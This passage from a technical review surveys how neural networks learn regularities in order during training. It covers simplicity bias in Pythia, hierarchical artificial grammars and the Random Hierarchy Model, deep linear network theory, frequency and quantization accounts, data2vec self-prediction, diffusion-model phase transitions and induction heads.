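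To check this, Belrose and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with public copies saved throughout training. They generated two kinds of artificial text from the frequencies in Pythia's training data. Unigram text draws each token independently, and bigram text draws each token according to the one before it. The lowest possible average loss is 2.89 bits per byte on unigram text and 2.04 on bigram text. The models' loss on both reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text than for bigram text, and then rose until about step 1,000. Models predict these texts less accurately once they begin to use grammatical patterns that the texts lack.

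The loss then fell again, which had not happened with images. The likely cause is in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to patterns in the text it is processing. After step 8,000, the largest Pythia model's loss on bigram text fell from the start of a sequence to its end, as one would expect if the model were adapting to the text's statistics. However, this evidence rests on timing, and the smallest models got worse again late in training.

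Choshen and colleagues found a similar progression in grammar. They used 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and checked which sentence a model assigned the higher probability. A small GPT-2 model first resembled a unigram model, then became most similar to a bigram model. Its predictions initially depended more on which words had come before than on their order, and only later on wider context and sentence structure. On a few sets, its score started high and then fell sharply. In one of these, always preferring words like "she" to words like "herself" gives a perfect score, so a model with crude word preferences can score higher than a more sophisticated one.

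In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of texts. The loss on a token typically stayed high, dropped within a short stretch of training, and then leveled off. They defined the token's learning time as the middle of the drop. For each token, they also found the shortest context that gave 90 percent of the full context's predictive performance. Tokens that needed more context were learned later on average, and this trend continued beyond 256 tokens of context.

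However, a regularity that spans a long context can still be low-order. For example, a name 200 tokens back can help predict the next token, and the regularity involves only that pair. The study supports the idea that networks learn short-range regularities first, but it doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of how many tokens must be combined.

### Simple parts that join later

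Some complex regularities combine simple ones that a network has already learned. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studies a unit in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that is active on German text. In the finished model, units in later layers detect and continue common German token strings, but only when the German unit is active.

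The German unit and the ability to complete a set of German trigrams (three-token strings) both appeared around the tenth training checkpoint, but at first the ability hardly depended on the unit. Before the thirtieth checkpoint, fixing the unit at its average value for English text had almost no effect on the model's loss on the trigrams. By the end of training, it more than doubled that loss.

The connection formed gradually, and the model became no better at predicting the trigrams. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the connection reduces interference. If features overlap, as the superposition hypothesis holds, text in other languages may partly activate the trigram units. Requiring the German unit to be active would then prevent false alarms. They did not test this. They chose trigrams for which the German unit mattered a lot, so the result doesn't show how common such combinations are.

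### A grammar whose broadest categories come first

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) seem to show the opposite order in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial language. Each sentence has one token from each of four 40-token categories, in the order M, N, P, Q. N, P and Q each have two halves, and their tokens in a sentence must come from matching halves, so N₁ goes with P₁ and Q₁. The halves of P and Q divide again into groups of ten, which must also match, so P₁₁ goes only with Q₁₁. A filler token at the start or end keeps the model from relying on fixed positions.

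One model was trained for 150,000 steps, and its embeddings of the P and Q tokens were plotted at regular intervals. By step 24,000 the P tokens had separated from the Q tokens, with no visible structure inside either cluster. The halves had separated by step 69,000 and the groups of ten by step 134,000.

A hundred further models showed the same order in their predictions. At step 15,000, one of them ranked all 40 Q tokens above every other token after an M-N₁-P₁₁ prompt, but mixed the four groups of Q together. It overgeneralized within Q, ranking some tokens from Q₁₂ and Q₂₁ above tokens from Q₁₁, although only Q₁₁ had followed P₁₁ in training. The researchers conclude that transformers learn the most abstract patterns first and then narrow them down.

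This is compatible with a bias toward simple statistics, because "abstract" here means broad. Every rule in this grammar concerns pairs of tokens. A table of which P tokens occur with which Q tokens captures even the narrowest rule, and once the P token is known, M and N don't help predict Q, so there is no third-order regularity to learn. Since the experiment holds the order of the statistics fixed, something else must determine which ones the model learns first.

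### Strength in deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) had already worked out the order of learning for a simpler system in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. Their network has two layers of weights and can only multiply and add. Given an item, such as a canary, it learns to list the item's properties.

For example, a table might list the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table into modes. Each mode connects a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and its singular value s measures how strong the connection is. The strongest mode, with s = √7 (about 2.6), covers what all four items share. The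 next, with s = √3 (about 1.7), separates animals from plants. The last two, each with s = 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

Let a be the strength of a mode that the network has learned so far. This is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second, each of which grows faster when the other is larger. The result, in suitable units of time, is

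da/dt = 2a(s − a)

A mode with a tiny starting size e barely grows at first, then rises quickly and levels off at its strength s after a time of about (1/s) ln(s/e). With e = 0.01, a mode of strength 4 takes about 1.5 units and a mode of strength 1 takes about 4.6. In the four-item example, the times are 2.1, 3.0 and 4.6, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon. In a single-layer network, a mode's size a follows da/dt = s − a. This network learns all modes at about the same time, because a stronger mode grows faster but must also reach a larger size.

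Broader distinctions usually have larger singular values in data with a tree structure, so a deep linear network learns them first. The network also overgeneralizes. When it has learned "animal" but has not yet separated the canary from the salmon, it partly associates flying with the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. The transformers that predicted Q₁₂ after P₁₁ made the same kind of mistake.

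We can apply the theory to the 2026 grammar by imagining a linear network that predicts the Q token from the three tokens before it. The P token carries all three levels with equal strength, so a network that saw only P would learn them at the same time. But the N token also indicates which half of Q to expect, and the M and N tokens both indicate that some Q token is coming. Together, these contributions give strengths in the ratio √3 : √2 : 1, from the broadest level to the most specific. The table gives times relative to the slowest level and omits the logarithm, which has little effect.

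| What the network learns | Tokens that carry it | Strength | Predicted time | Observed step | Observed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q follows | M, N, P | 1.73 | 0.58 | 24,000 | 0.18 |
| Which half of Q | N, P | 1.41 | 0.71 | 69,000 | 0.51 |
| Which ten tokens of Q | P | 1 | 1 | 134,000 | 1 |

The predicted order is right, but the observed gaps are much wider. The observed steps come from plots of embeddings rather than from predictions of Q, and the transformer is not linear. It also had to predict N and P, which the broad categories also help with, and its embeddings had only four numbers each, which may have delayed the finer distinctions. The theory also explains why the broadest categories still came first when Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott rearranged M, N and P in front of Q, since the strengths above don't depend on the order of those three tokens.

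The two findings are compatible because the simplicity bias concerns the order in which networks learn pairwise and higher-order statistics, while the grammar finding concerns the order in which they learn strong and weak pairwise statistics. Saxe and colleagues' theory explains only the grammar finding, since a linear network responds only to pairwise statistics.

The theory also gives reason to doubt that the broadest pattern is always learned first. If birds and fish differ so much that their properties are negatively correlated, "bird" can have a larger singular value than "animal." Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott say they are certain that language models don't learn to assemble word fragments before they learn grammar. Their artificial language can't establish this because it has no chunks. Every P₁₁ token is followed equally often by ten different Q tokens. In English, "northeaster" is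 nearly always followed by "n," and a frequent, reliable string can be a stronger regularity than a loose category.

### How much frequency explains

A mode's strength depends partly on its frequency. If an association appears in twice as many training examples, its entry in the average that drives learning doubles. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of how networks change during training, raises the possibility that frequency is the whole explanation. Networks might favor whatever occurs disproportionately often, and natural data might happen to contain many frequent patterns that are low-order.

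One theory of training does start from frequency. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate facts and skills, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. The kth most frequent quantum helps with a share p_k of the data, proportional to k^−(α+1). If a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it, then D training examples are enough for the n most frequent quanta, where

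D · p_n = τ, so n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1))

Each new quantum is rarer than the last, so additional data brings diminishing returns. With α = 0.4, the hundredth quantum is about 630 times rarer than the first. A network trained on ten times as much data learns about 5.2 times as many quanta, which roughly halves the loss that more learning could remove.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks that differed in frequency but not in difficulty. In each task, the network received 100 bits and had to determine whether three particular ones contained an odd number of 1s. Any two of the three bits give no information about the answer, so the network had to use all three. It learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. Its loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, but its total loss fell smoothly because the drops came at different times.

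The evidence is weaker for real language. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped those whose losses would change the model's weights in similar ways. In one group, the tokens continued numerical sequences. The groups' sizes fell with rank at a slope of −1.24. The theory implied −1.08, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The loss on most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, and the researchers call the assumption that all knowledge comes in discrete pieces probably their riskiest.

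The sudden drops in loss that Wang, Yang and colleagues measured for single tokens fit the quantization model better. They also found that frequent tokens were learned earlier. But they fitted each token's loss with a single-step curve, which picks out the main drop and can hide smaller ones. A sudden drop also doesn't show that a single skill caused it.

Frequency alone also can't determine the order of learning if some skills depend on others. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. For example, one simple task turns "run" into "running," and a combined task turns "run" into "RUNNING." Models from four families reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and combined tasks usually came after their parts. The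 similarity disappeared when the researchers measured each task against the model's own best score, so it partly reflects which tasks are hard to do well at all.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes an alternative "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. It says that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps, and that the Domino model seems closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim a full match.

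Wang, Yang and colleagues came close to separating difficulty from frequency by training a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. The model learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. The experiment doesn't fully control for frequency, because long expressions also give practice in the steps that short ones need. But the frequency of each kind of problem can't easily explain this order on its own.

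### Counting occurrences in the training data

How many occurrences does a large model need? Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for an answer in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet," many layers of computation connect its internal state for the name, s, with the state that produces the answer, o. For some relations, a single linear rule approximates all of that computation:

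o ≈ Ws + b

The weights W and offset b are the same for every musician. One operation therefore connects all the pairs in a relation with such a rule, which makes the relation more than a list of memorized pairs. The researchers estimated each rule from eight examples. They then used the rule to alter the state for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of successful changes is the rule's causality score.

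They compared these scores with how often subjects and objects had appeared together in the training data. They used two sizes of OLMo, a model with public data and checkpoints, and an older model, GPT-J. For the OLMo models, the scores had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the pair appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and about 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. These thresholds held whether the model reached them early or late in training.

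A model can also give correct answers without such a rule. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, yet the larger OLMo named the right constellation 84 percent of the time when given a few examples, even though the causality score for that relation was only 44 percent. The thresholds therefore describe when a relation takes a simple form inside the model, and correct answers may require far fewer occurrences.

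The link between frequency and linear rules was strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could train a program on OLMo to estimate how often a word had appeared in the training data from how well linear rules worked for it. On GPT-J, the program's estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for a program that used only the model's answers and their probabilities. Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times, but the program estimated 5,826 occurrences when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

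All of this evidence is correlational. Relations between countries and capitals differ from relations between stars and constellations in more than frequency, and a measuring method may find common concepts more easily, which is also a concern with sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues note that deliberate changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence, but that researchers rarely make them at realistic scale because of the cost. Wang, Yang and colleagues made one such change with a 290-million-parameter model. They gave more weight to texts with many tokens that the model was about to learn, and the loss on unseen text fell 11 percent faster. This shows that the mix of data affects learning speed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one concept's frequency.

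Image recognition also depends on frequency, but more gradually. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in the captioned pictures used to train models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with text. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of its count. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of a bird species raised accuracy by ten percentage points, another ten points would take about 100,000 pictures in total.

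In 2025 Wiedemer and colleagues tested CLIP models on images with combinations of objects that had never appeared together in training. They could predict performance from how often each object had appeared on its own, so the models did not need to see each combination. Needing many examples of every combination would have been a serious limit.

In the artificial grammar, how often a pattern occurs depends on the unit being counted. Apart from the filler tokens, each four-token sequence occurs once in the full set of 320,000 sentences. Each permitted pair of a P token and a Q token occurs in 800 sentences, and every sentence contains some P token with some Q token. A learner that treats the 40 Q tokens alike can therefore use far more evidence than one that counts whole sentences. For some artificial grammars, researchers can calculate how many examples it takes to find a group like the Q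 tokens.

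## How interchangeable patterns become an abstract category

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced one such family of grammars, the Random Hierarchy Model, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. Each string starts as a class label. The grammar replaces the label with a row of s hidden symbols, replaces each hidden symbol with a row of s lower-level ones, and stops after L rounds, when only visible tokens remain. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol has m rules. The grammar picks one of these rules at random each time it replaces that symbol. The rules are also randomly generated, except that no two symbols can produce the same row, so a row always identifies the symbol that produced it.

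Rows with the same parent are synonyms. The model is meant to resemble pictures as well as language. For example, a face contains eyes and a mouth, each of which can look several different ways, and each version is a combination of edges.

### A grammar small enough to work by hand

The following grammar has two levels, two rules per symbol and rows of two. The visible tokens are w, x, y and z.

| Symbol | First rule | Second rule |
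|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | A B | C A |
| Class 2 | B D | D C |
| A | w x | y z |
| B | x w | z y |
| C | w w | z x |
| D | y y | x z |

The pair AB can become wxxw, wxzy, yzxw or yzzy. The strings wxxw and yzzy have no letters in common, although they have the same parents at every level. The strings zxyz and zyxz contain the same letters, but zxyz comes from CA (class 1) and zyxz comes from BD (class 2). A learner that grouped strings by their letters would get both cases wrong.

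The grammar produces 16 strings. A learner given only these strings can still find the hidden symbols by recording which letter follows each opening pair.

| Opening pair | Next letter (each half the time) | Hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|
| wx | x or z | A |
| yz | x or z | A |
| xw | x or y | B |
| zy | x or y | B |
| ww | w or y | C |
| zx | w or y | C |
| yy | w or z | D |
| xz | w or z | D |

The pairs wx and yz have the same continuations because the grammar chooses a spelling for A without regard to the rest of the string. Synonyms therefore have identical correlations with everything outside them. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, write the correlation between a row T and a symbol Z elsewhere in the string as

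C(t, z) = P(T = t, Z = z) − P(T = t)P(Z = z)

For wx followed by x, this is 1/16 − (1/8 × 1/4) = 1/32, and it is also 1/32 for yz followed by x. It is −1/32 for ww, which x never follows.

A learner that has detected the match can replace wx and yz with one label throughout the data. The 16 strings then reduce to AB, CA, BD and DC. In a deeper grammar, these pairs would have neighbors of their own, so the learner could compare contexts again to find the next level of symbols.

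Repeated merging produces categories too large to list. Suppose each hidden symbol has four rules, and each rule replaces it with a row of two symbols from the level below. A symbol one level above the tokens then covers 4 strings. Two levels up it covers 64, three levels up 16,384, and four levels up about a billion. Such a category can't be reduced to one pattern, and its members may have no tokens in common.

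Class labels can guide the merging too. In the example, wx and yz occur only in class 1, whether they come first or second. The pairs ww and zx occur in class 1 when they come first and in class 2 when they come second.

### Merging inside trained networks

To find out whether networks merge synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues defined the synonymic sensitivity of a layer:

S = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² ÷ average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

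Here f(x) is the layer's activity for string x, x′ is the same string with each row at a chosen level replaced by a random synonym, and y is an unrelated string. A value of 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the activity as much as switching to an unrelated string. A value of 0 means that the activity depends on the parents but not on which synonyms the grammar used for them.

Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every patch of the input, were trained to name the class of each string. With enough examples, the second and all later layers became insensitive to swaps of the lowest-level rows. Insensitivity to swaps one level higher began at the third layer, and so on up the hierarchy. The first layer could not become insensitive to swaps because a single linear step can't in general give unrelated rows the same value.

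The sensitivity and the error on new strings fell at the same training-set size, for grammars with different numbers of symbols and levels. This is good evidence that the networks solve the task by merging synonyms, although the researchers did not disable the merged representations to see whether performance dropped.

Networks with only two layers did much worse. They needed a number of examples proportional to the number of strings the grammar can produce, which grows exponentially with string length. A grammar with 8 classes, 8 symbols per level, 4 rules per symbol, 5 levels and rows of two can produce about 37 quintillion strings. A likely reason shallow networks needed so many examples is that they have no later layers in which to treat merged rows as new symbols, so they must learn the many combinations of rows separately.

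Depth alone isn't enough. Deep networks also failed when trained in a "lazy" regime, in which the internal features barely change, and on grammars with no correlation between individual rows and classes. The small grammar behaves this way if we change its top rules to AB or CD for class 1 and AD or CB for class 2. Each half of the string then occurs equally often in both classes, and A and C each precede B half the time and D half the time, so neither the label nor the neighboring pair distinguishes A from C. On larger grammars of this kind, deep networks did little better than guessing even after training on more than 90 percent of all possible strings.

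In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn these grammars from about m^L examples if gradient descent trains one layer at a time. The proof requires that the label carry a usable signal about the lowest rows and that the network's patches match the grammar's rows from the start. Experiments suggest that shallow networks need exponentially more data, but this is still a conjecture.

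### How many examples merging takes

A learner has to estimate correlations from a limited sample, so it can merge synonyms reliably only when the correlations of non-synonyms differ by more than the sampling error. Cagnetta and colleagues used this condition to predict how many labeled examples a network needs.

The grammar with 8 classes, 8 symbols per level, 4 rules per symbol and 5 levels chooses a rule five times between a given class label and the visible pair at a given position, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 routes. These routes lead to 8 × 4 = 32 possible pairs, so each pair has 32 routes on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies between pairs by about √32, or 18 percent of the average. Synonyms have the same number of routes, so this variation distinguishes one group of synonyms from another.

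With P training examples, a given pair appears in a given class and position about P/(8 × 32) times. The relative sampling error of that count is one over its square root. It falls to 18 percent when the count reaches 32, which requires P = 8,192. Writing n_c for the number of classes, the general result is

P ≈ n_c m^L

The trained networks followed this formula closely. In this example, strings are 32 tokens long and m^L equals the square of that length, so the number of examples needed grows as a power of the length instead of exponentially. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) finds that diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, also need only polynomially many examples to learn these grammars.

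Korchinski and colleagues compare labeled training, the token prediction that language models use, and a method in which a network predicts its own internal representations. The figures in the table leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| What the learner predicts | Examples needed | With n_c = v = 8, m = 4, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | n_c m^L | 8,192 |
| Tokens | v m^(L+1) | 32,768 |
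| Its own representations | v m³ | 512 |

The differences come from how many rules separate a row from what the learner predicts. Each of these rules mixes m alternatives together, which multiplies the number of examples needed to detect the correlation by m. For class labels, the lowest rows are the hardest to merge because L rules separate them from the label.

For token prediction, the highest hidden symbols take the most examples to learn. Three rules connect a row to a token in the neighboring row. In the small grammar, one rule turns A into wx, another puts A next to B, and a third turns B into xw. The lowest merges therefore take about v m³ examples, or 512. Each higher level adds another rule between the symbols and the tokens, so the next three levels need 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 examples.

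In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) gave a higher estimate of about v m^(2L−1), or two million examples for this grammar, because the learner had to detect correlations between visible tokens at opposite ends of the string. In the newer estimate, the learner can use symbols it has already recovered as the context for a token. Both estimates are v m³ for the lowest hidden symbols.

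### Learning from one's own representations

Once a learner has replaced every pair with its parent, it can predict a neighboring parent instead of a neighboring token. Those parents are again only three rules away from the rows at their level, so every level is as easy to learn as the first. The number of examples needed therefore stays near v m³ however deep the tree is, apart from a logarithmic factor.

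Korchinski and colleagues first proved this for a clustering algorithm. For each row, the algorithm records how often each symbol occurs in a neighboring row, as in the table of opening pairs above. It then groups rows with similar records into v clusters, replaces each row with the name of its cluster, and repeats the process. The proof assumes that all permitted rows are about equally common, that different parents have clearly different contexts, and that the grammar forbids a substantial share of possible rows. The last assumption is needed because a grammar that allows every row has no correlations between tokens.

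They also built a neural version, a stack of modules that each predict a neighboring symbol and then cluster the predictions. The number of examples it needed grew as m to the power 2.9, close to the predicted 3, and stayed the same when they increased the grammar's depth from three levels to seven.

An existing method called data2vec turned out to behave in nearly the same way, though it has no separate clustering step. It trains a "student" network on text with some tokens hidden, while a "teacher" network receives the full text. The student learns to predict the teacher's internal activity at the hidden positions. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

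At first the teacher's activity mostly reflects the tokens, so the student learns what it would learn from ordinary token prediction, including the lowest merges. As the teacher takes on the student's weights, its activity starts to reflect the merged symbols. The student must then predict these symbols too, which allows it to find the next level up.

On four-level grammars, data2vec's data requirement grew as m to the power 2.8, while that of same-size transformers that predicted hidden tokens grew as m⁵, as the formula predicts. When Korchinski and colleagues swapped synonyms in data2vec's input, its activity changed less at every hidden level than it did for unrelated strings. Their explanation of why this happens is less rigorous than the proof for the clustering algorithm. It assumes that a network extracts any correlation that rises above sampling noise, and that the teacher's activity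 encodes the symbols learned so far in linear form.

A network that predicts its own activity could make the task trivial by producing the same activity for every input. Korchinski and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen as long as the teacher's activity contains something the student hasn't learned yet, though it might happen once the student has learned the last level.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA) are a related family of methods that also train networks to predict representations. Some researchers have proposed stacking several of these networks to get increasingly abstract representations. Korchinski and colleagues suspect that stacking adds little because a single data2vec network already learns progressively higher levels of the hierarchy, but they did not test JEPA itself.

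None of these methods can recover the class labels without supervision. After all the merging, the small grammar leaves four equally common pairs, AB, CA, BD and DC, with nothing around them. Four pairs can form two classes of two in three ways, and all three give the same 16 strings with the same frequencies, so the data contain no evidence for choosing among them. A learner can find a category from unlabeled data only if something else in the data depends on it, and here only the pair directly below the label depends on the label.

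At that point, however, the learner needs few labels. Korchinski and colleagues estimate about v m, or 32 in the larger example, because the learner only has to find out which class each top row belongs to.

### Transformers trained on ambiguous grammars

Parsing is easy in the Random Hierarchy Model because every row has one possible parent and every tree has the same shape. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) dropped both conditions in *Physics of Language Models*. Most levels of their main grammars have only three symbols, and each rule produces two or three symbols. The same short stretch of tokens can come from several parents, and strings can be hundreds of tokens long. Working out the tree usually requires considering large parts of the string together.

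They trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small to predict the next token in such strings, then used linear probes to look for the hidden symbols. On the hardest grammar, using a version of GPT-2 that tracks the distances between tokens, the probe identified the symbols just above the tokens 100 percent of the time and those at the next four levels 93 to 98 percent of the time. The same kind of probe scored between 45 and 71 percent on an untrained network, so a good part of the raw accuracy comes from the small number of symbols and from what the probe itself can learn, while the gain over that baseline comes from training.

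Information about a phrase was available near its last token, the first point at which a left-to-right model has processed the whole phrase. Attention also tended to run from the end of one phrase to the end of an adjacent one. Allen-Zhu and Li take this as strong evidence that the model works much like dynamic programming, a standard parsing method that finds small phrases and joins neighbors into larger ones. The patterns fit that account, but probes and attention weights don't establish that the model computes its predictions this way.

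A further experiment replaced each of the three visible symbols with a bag of interchangeable tokens, much as "noun" stands for many words. The bags held 300 tokens in all, and some tokens belonged to more than one bag. After training, tokens from the same bag had similar embeddings. The model had learned the categories without labels, from the positions their members could fill.

### Chunks with a gap in them

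A phrase such as "as ___ as possible" combines a chunk with a category. The outer words are fixed, but "soon," "quickly" and many other words can fill the gap. In *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences*, Wu, Dayan and colleagues (2024) describe a model they built that learns such patterns. They call the gap a variable.

The model reads a sequence by repeatedly taking the longest matching chunk from its dictionary, and counts which chunks follow which. If two chunks occur together significantly more often than chance predicts, it joins them into a new chunk. If several chunks occur between the same two neighbors, it groups them into a variable. For example, if ABC and DC each appear after A and before ED, the model creates a variable V that stands for either one and stores A-V-ED as a new chunk. It then reads the sequence again with the larger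 dictionary, so variables can be inside chunks that are inside other variables.

Wu and colleagues compared the model with LZ78, a Lempel-Ziv method that builds a dictionary as it reads, on 1,000-character samples from four kinds of English text. Relative to the text, the new model's dictionary had between a sixth and a third as many entries as LZ78's. But LZ78 divided the text into fewer pieces for every kind except speech to children. A variable also doesn't specify which of its members occurred, so recording the member takes extra bits. With more layers of variables, the model's chunks covered longer stretches but left more of their content unspecified. However, the model then assigned higher probability to new sequences with the same underlying structure.

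They also compared the model with 112 people who had to memorize sequences of 12 colors. One group practiced a fixed sequence for 40 trials. For the other group, three positions varied at random among the same three colors. Both groups then practiced a new sequence with variable positions, and the group that had practiced with variation recalled it faster. People took longer to recall sequences to which the model assigned a lower probability, with a correlation of 0.86 in the first part and 0.70 in the second.

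The group difference alone doesn't show that people learned variables, because an earlier version of the model that learns only chunks also assigned the new sequences a higher probability after varied practice.

GPT-2 and several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed no such benefit when the researchers gave them the same sequences as text. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, so we can infer little about current ones. The researchers also wrote each sequence as an unbroken run of letters, such as "BADFDCBFFEDB," which a tokenizer may have split in places that hid the pattern.

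The model can place a variable only between two chunks, never at the start or end of a sequence. It also can't represent two chunks separated by a varying number of other chunks.

### Predictions checked on real text and images

Natural language violates most of the assumptions of the Random Hierarchy Model. Sentences have trees of many shapes, "saw" can be a noun or a verb, and some constructions are far more common than others. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) mentions an extension in which rule frequencies at one level follow a power law, but the data requirements above assume equal frequencies.

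Cagnetta and Wyart tested one consequence of the theory on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles. Correlations between characters weaken with distance, so only short-range ones should be detectable in a small training set, and a model trained on it should gain nothing from context beyond that range. In the Shakespeare text, correlations fell roughly as distance to the power −1.4. Sampling error falls as the inverse square root of the amount of data, so the useful context should grow as the amount of data to the power 1/2.8. Doubling the useful context would therefore take about seven times as much text. The losses of transformers trained with different context lengths and amounts of text matched this prediction. The result supports the link between the amount of data and the range of usable correlations, but doesn't show that the transformers merged synonyms, since correlations can also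 weaken with distance in text without a hidden tree.

Diffusion models provide a more direct test of hierarchy. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to photographs and had a diffusion model remove it. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the top symbol should abruptly become unrecoverable at some noise level, while lower symbols fade gradually. Above that level, removing the noise can produce a string of a different class that still contains pieces of the old one.

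The photographs behaved similarly. With a little noise, only details changed. Past a threshold, the subject itself changed but some details survived, so a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears. The researchers measured this by comparing the original and new images in the layers of an image classifier. Similarity in the final layer dropped sharply around the middle of the noising process, while similarity in the early layers declined smoothly and ended up higher than in the later ones. This is nearly the opposite of earlier work, which had reported that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features.

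A follow-up by Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, looked at which parts change together. If a hidden symbol changes, the tokens below it are likely to change as a block, and these blocks should be largest near the threshold where the top symbol changes. The researchers hid some of the tokens in Wikipedia passages and had a language diffusion model fill them in. Only isolated words changed when they hid few tokens. The distance over which changes were correlated peaked at seven or eight tokens when they hid about 60 percent, and shrank when they hid more. Image patches also showed a peak, at 60 to 70 percent of the way to pure noise.

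As a control, they analyzed artificial data with correlations that weaken with distance but no hidden tree. The correlated regions kept growing until the noise was complete, without peaking earlier. Pairwise correlations of this kind therefore can't explain the peak, although some other structure without a tree might.

The formulas for how much data a learner needs have been tested much less stringently outside artificial grammars. Cagnetta and colleagues applied theirs to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 rules per symbol, they estimated that a network would need about 1,000 to 30,000 pictures, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose those values because they seemed reasonable, and the range is so wide that the agreement is not very surprising.

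Korchinski and colleagues suggest that predicting tokens may be one reason language models need over 100,000 times as much text as a child hears. To test this, they propose training data2vec and a next-token model of the same design on increasing amounts of data. If the theory applies to these models, data2vec should perform much better when data are scarce, and the gap should close as data become plentiful.

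Real language also lacks the exact synonyms that the theory relies on. In the grammars, synonyms are defined as rows with the same parent, and such rows have identical contexts. Even "sofa" and "couch" have slightly different contexts, so a learner that merges words by context needs a threshold for how much difference to ignore, and it may merge "hot" with "cold."

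## Copying strings and copying meanings in language models

A language model that treats "sofa" and "couch" almost alike can still repeat a sentence about a sofa without changing the word, so it must keep the exact string as well as the meaning. Copying experiments can separate the two by having a model repeat nonsense, which it can do only token by token, and translate sentences, which requires keeping the meaning while replacing the tokens.

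### How an induction head works

An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position in a text. It also computes a key and a value at every position so far. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head adds to the current position. A head "attends" to the positions it weights heavily.

An induction head uses attention to continue a pattern that has already appeared. Barez and colleagues give the example ABCAB, where C should come next. The process has three steps:

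1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of C now records that B came before it.
2. At the second B, the induction head's query matches positions that record a preceding B, so the head attends to C.
3. The head raises the score of the token it attends to, which makes C more likely to come next.

This takes two layers of attention because the two positions that must match share no information at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out.

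The result is the same as the Lempel-Ziv instruction "back 3, copy 1." The string can be rare in the training data or meaningless, because one earlier occurrence in the prompt is enough. Repetition is so common in text that training strongly rewards this mechanism. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) trained models on data in which 31.7 percent of tokens completed a pair that had already appeared in the same context.

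Researchers usually find induction heads by giving a model a random sequence twice and measuring how much each head attends to the token that came next the first time. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) did this with eight small models. The best head in each scored between 0.87 and 0.98, where chance is about 0.01. Disabling that head clearly affected copying in three of the models, but had a weak or statistically insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled all the induction heads at once. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did only somewhat better. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

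### Heads that carry whole words

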